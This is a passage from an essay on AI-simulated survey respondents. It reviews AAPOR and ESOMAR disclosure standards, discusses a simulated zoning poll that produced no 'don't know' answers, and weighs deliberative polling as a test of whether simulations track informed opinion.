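Polling bodies have so far concentrated on making sure that nobody mistakes simulated answers for real ones. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) commissioned the report by Rothschild and colleagues, whose co-chairs were David Rothschild of Microsoft Research and Jenny Marlar of Gallup. It rates synthetic responses as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. When AI acts as a respondent, researchers would have to disclose:

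- what the AI did, in plain language
- whether and how people checked its output
- how many humans answered
- which data are synthetic

The list has no item on "don't know" answers or other nonresponse. A firm could follow the whole list and still publish the simulated zoning result without mentioning that no simulated respondent was undecided. Readers would know from the label "synthetic" that the figures did not come from a poll, but they would not learn of this error.

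The report's separate advice on checking data warns about unrealistically high rates of "don't know". That check is sensible for a model that refuses a subject or overuses "hard to say", but a rate of zero on an obscure question is just as suspect. The report also suggests examining how results change when a model may volunteer "don't know" or refuse, which would help if researchers published what they found. It encourages, but does not require, a longer list of "enhanced" disclosures that includes known biases. A company that knew its simulation left out undecided people should report that there.

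AAPOR has also changed its professional code. Its *Call for Comments* proposed reserving terms such as "poll" and "survey" for data from humans, and *Your Vote Matters* reports that AAPOR's council unanimously approved a revised version and put it to the members. In the text dated June 2026, AAPOR (2026) defines respondents as human beings and distinguishes their answers from "silicon responses" and "digital twins".

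ESOMAR, an international association for market and opinion research, and the International Chamber of Commerce updated their joint code in 2025. The changes respond partly to growing use of AI and synthetic data, according to Daily Research News Online's *ESOMAR Code Gets Major Overhaul* (2025). ESOMAR's members must follow the code, and more than 60 associations in over 50 countries endorse it. Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026* presents it as adaptable to new technology. It isn't clear that the code would require anyone to report how often simulated people answered "don't know".

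A useful rule would require anyone who publishes a simulated result to state whether the model had a "don't know" option, how often the model chose it, and how often real people did when asked the same question in the same form. If nobody had asked real people, the publisher would have to say so.

### Decisions can't always wait

Defenders of simulation can fairly reply that somebody has to decide even when much of the public is unsure, and that the public's indecision doesn't take away anyone's authority to act. A chatbot will either answer a question about zoning or decline to, and a council that postpones a reform keeps the old rules in the meantime.

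The share of residents with no view may still affect how a council should act. A council that knew 29% had no view might run a trial, explain the proposal better or promise to review it after two years. If a simulation showed 59% in favour and nobody unsure, the council would have less reason to do any of these. Even a small poll of real people would give a rough "don't know" rate, and it could also be done quickly.

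Another fair reply is that the real rate of "don't know" answers depends on the form of the question. A council could avoid a 20% threshold by not offering "don't know". That is a good reason not to treat any single threshold as a fact about the public. Decision-makers could choose the question's form and the rule before seeing the results, or give each version to half the sample and see whether the decision changes. The question's form doesn't explain the simulated zoning result, though, because the model and the people received the same options.

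### Would an informed public agree with the simulation?

One defence of using a simulated public is that governments and AI developers should perhaps follow what people would think after learning about an issue and discussing it, rather than what they think now. It would then be an advantage for a simulated person to know more than a real one, and a simulation that gives fewer "don't know" answers might match a well-informed public.

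Both AI companies' experiments offer some support for the idea that quick answers are not enough. OpenAI notes that participants judged responses without weighing trade-offs between principles, and wants deeper methods that give people more time to deliberate. Huang and colleagues recommend more education and deliberation when consulting communities that have had little contact with generative AI.

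Deliberative Polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is an established way to measure informed opinion. People answer a survey, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) suggests that people change their opinions partly by selectively accepting well-reasoned arguments, which leads to complicated shifts that ordinary measures of polarisation can miss. A simulation would have to predict which arguments people accept as well as which ones they hear.

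Deliberation may not remove indecision either. In Zaller and Feldman's interviews, stopping to think made people more likely to show signs of conflict. Someone who starts with no view on zoning might come to understand both sides and still be unable to choose. A simulated public with no undecided people could therefore also misrepresent informed opinion.

Nobody can tell whether the simulated zoning result resembles informed opinion without asking people who have deliberated. Morris prompted for ordinary survey answers and had no deliberation to compare them with.

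| | Limit | Keep | Don't know | Distance from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 59% | 41% | 0% | |
| Real people before deliberation | 28% | 43% | 29% | 31 points |
| After deliberation, possibility 1 | 46% | 42% | 12% | 13 points |
| After deliberation, possibility 2 | 35% | 55% | 10% | 24 points |

In both cases, the simulation is closer to informed opinion than to the original poll. But it favours the right side only in the first, and even there, support falls short of a majority of all respondents. In the second case, being closer to informed opinion is not enough to defend the simulation.

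A proper test would use many real deliberations on different subjects. The model would receive each participant's first answers and briefing materials, then predict their final answers, including "don't know". As with referendums, it would have to make its predictions before the results were known. It should also beat a simple rule that applies the average change from earlier deliberations. If it passed on subjects unlike those in earlier tests, that would be good evidence that it can forecast informed opinion.

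Even then, a forecast would not do everything a deliberation does. Real participants can raise an objection the organisers missed, reject the choice of options or decide that the briefing is biased. They can also explain why they are still unsure, and their reasons may suggest a better proposal. A good simulation might be most useful for choosing which subjects to put before real participants, if it could predict which subjects leave people undecided.
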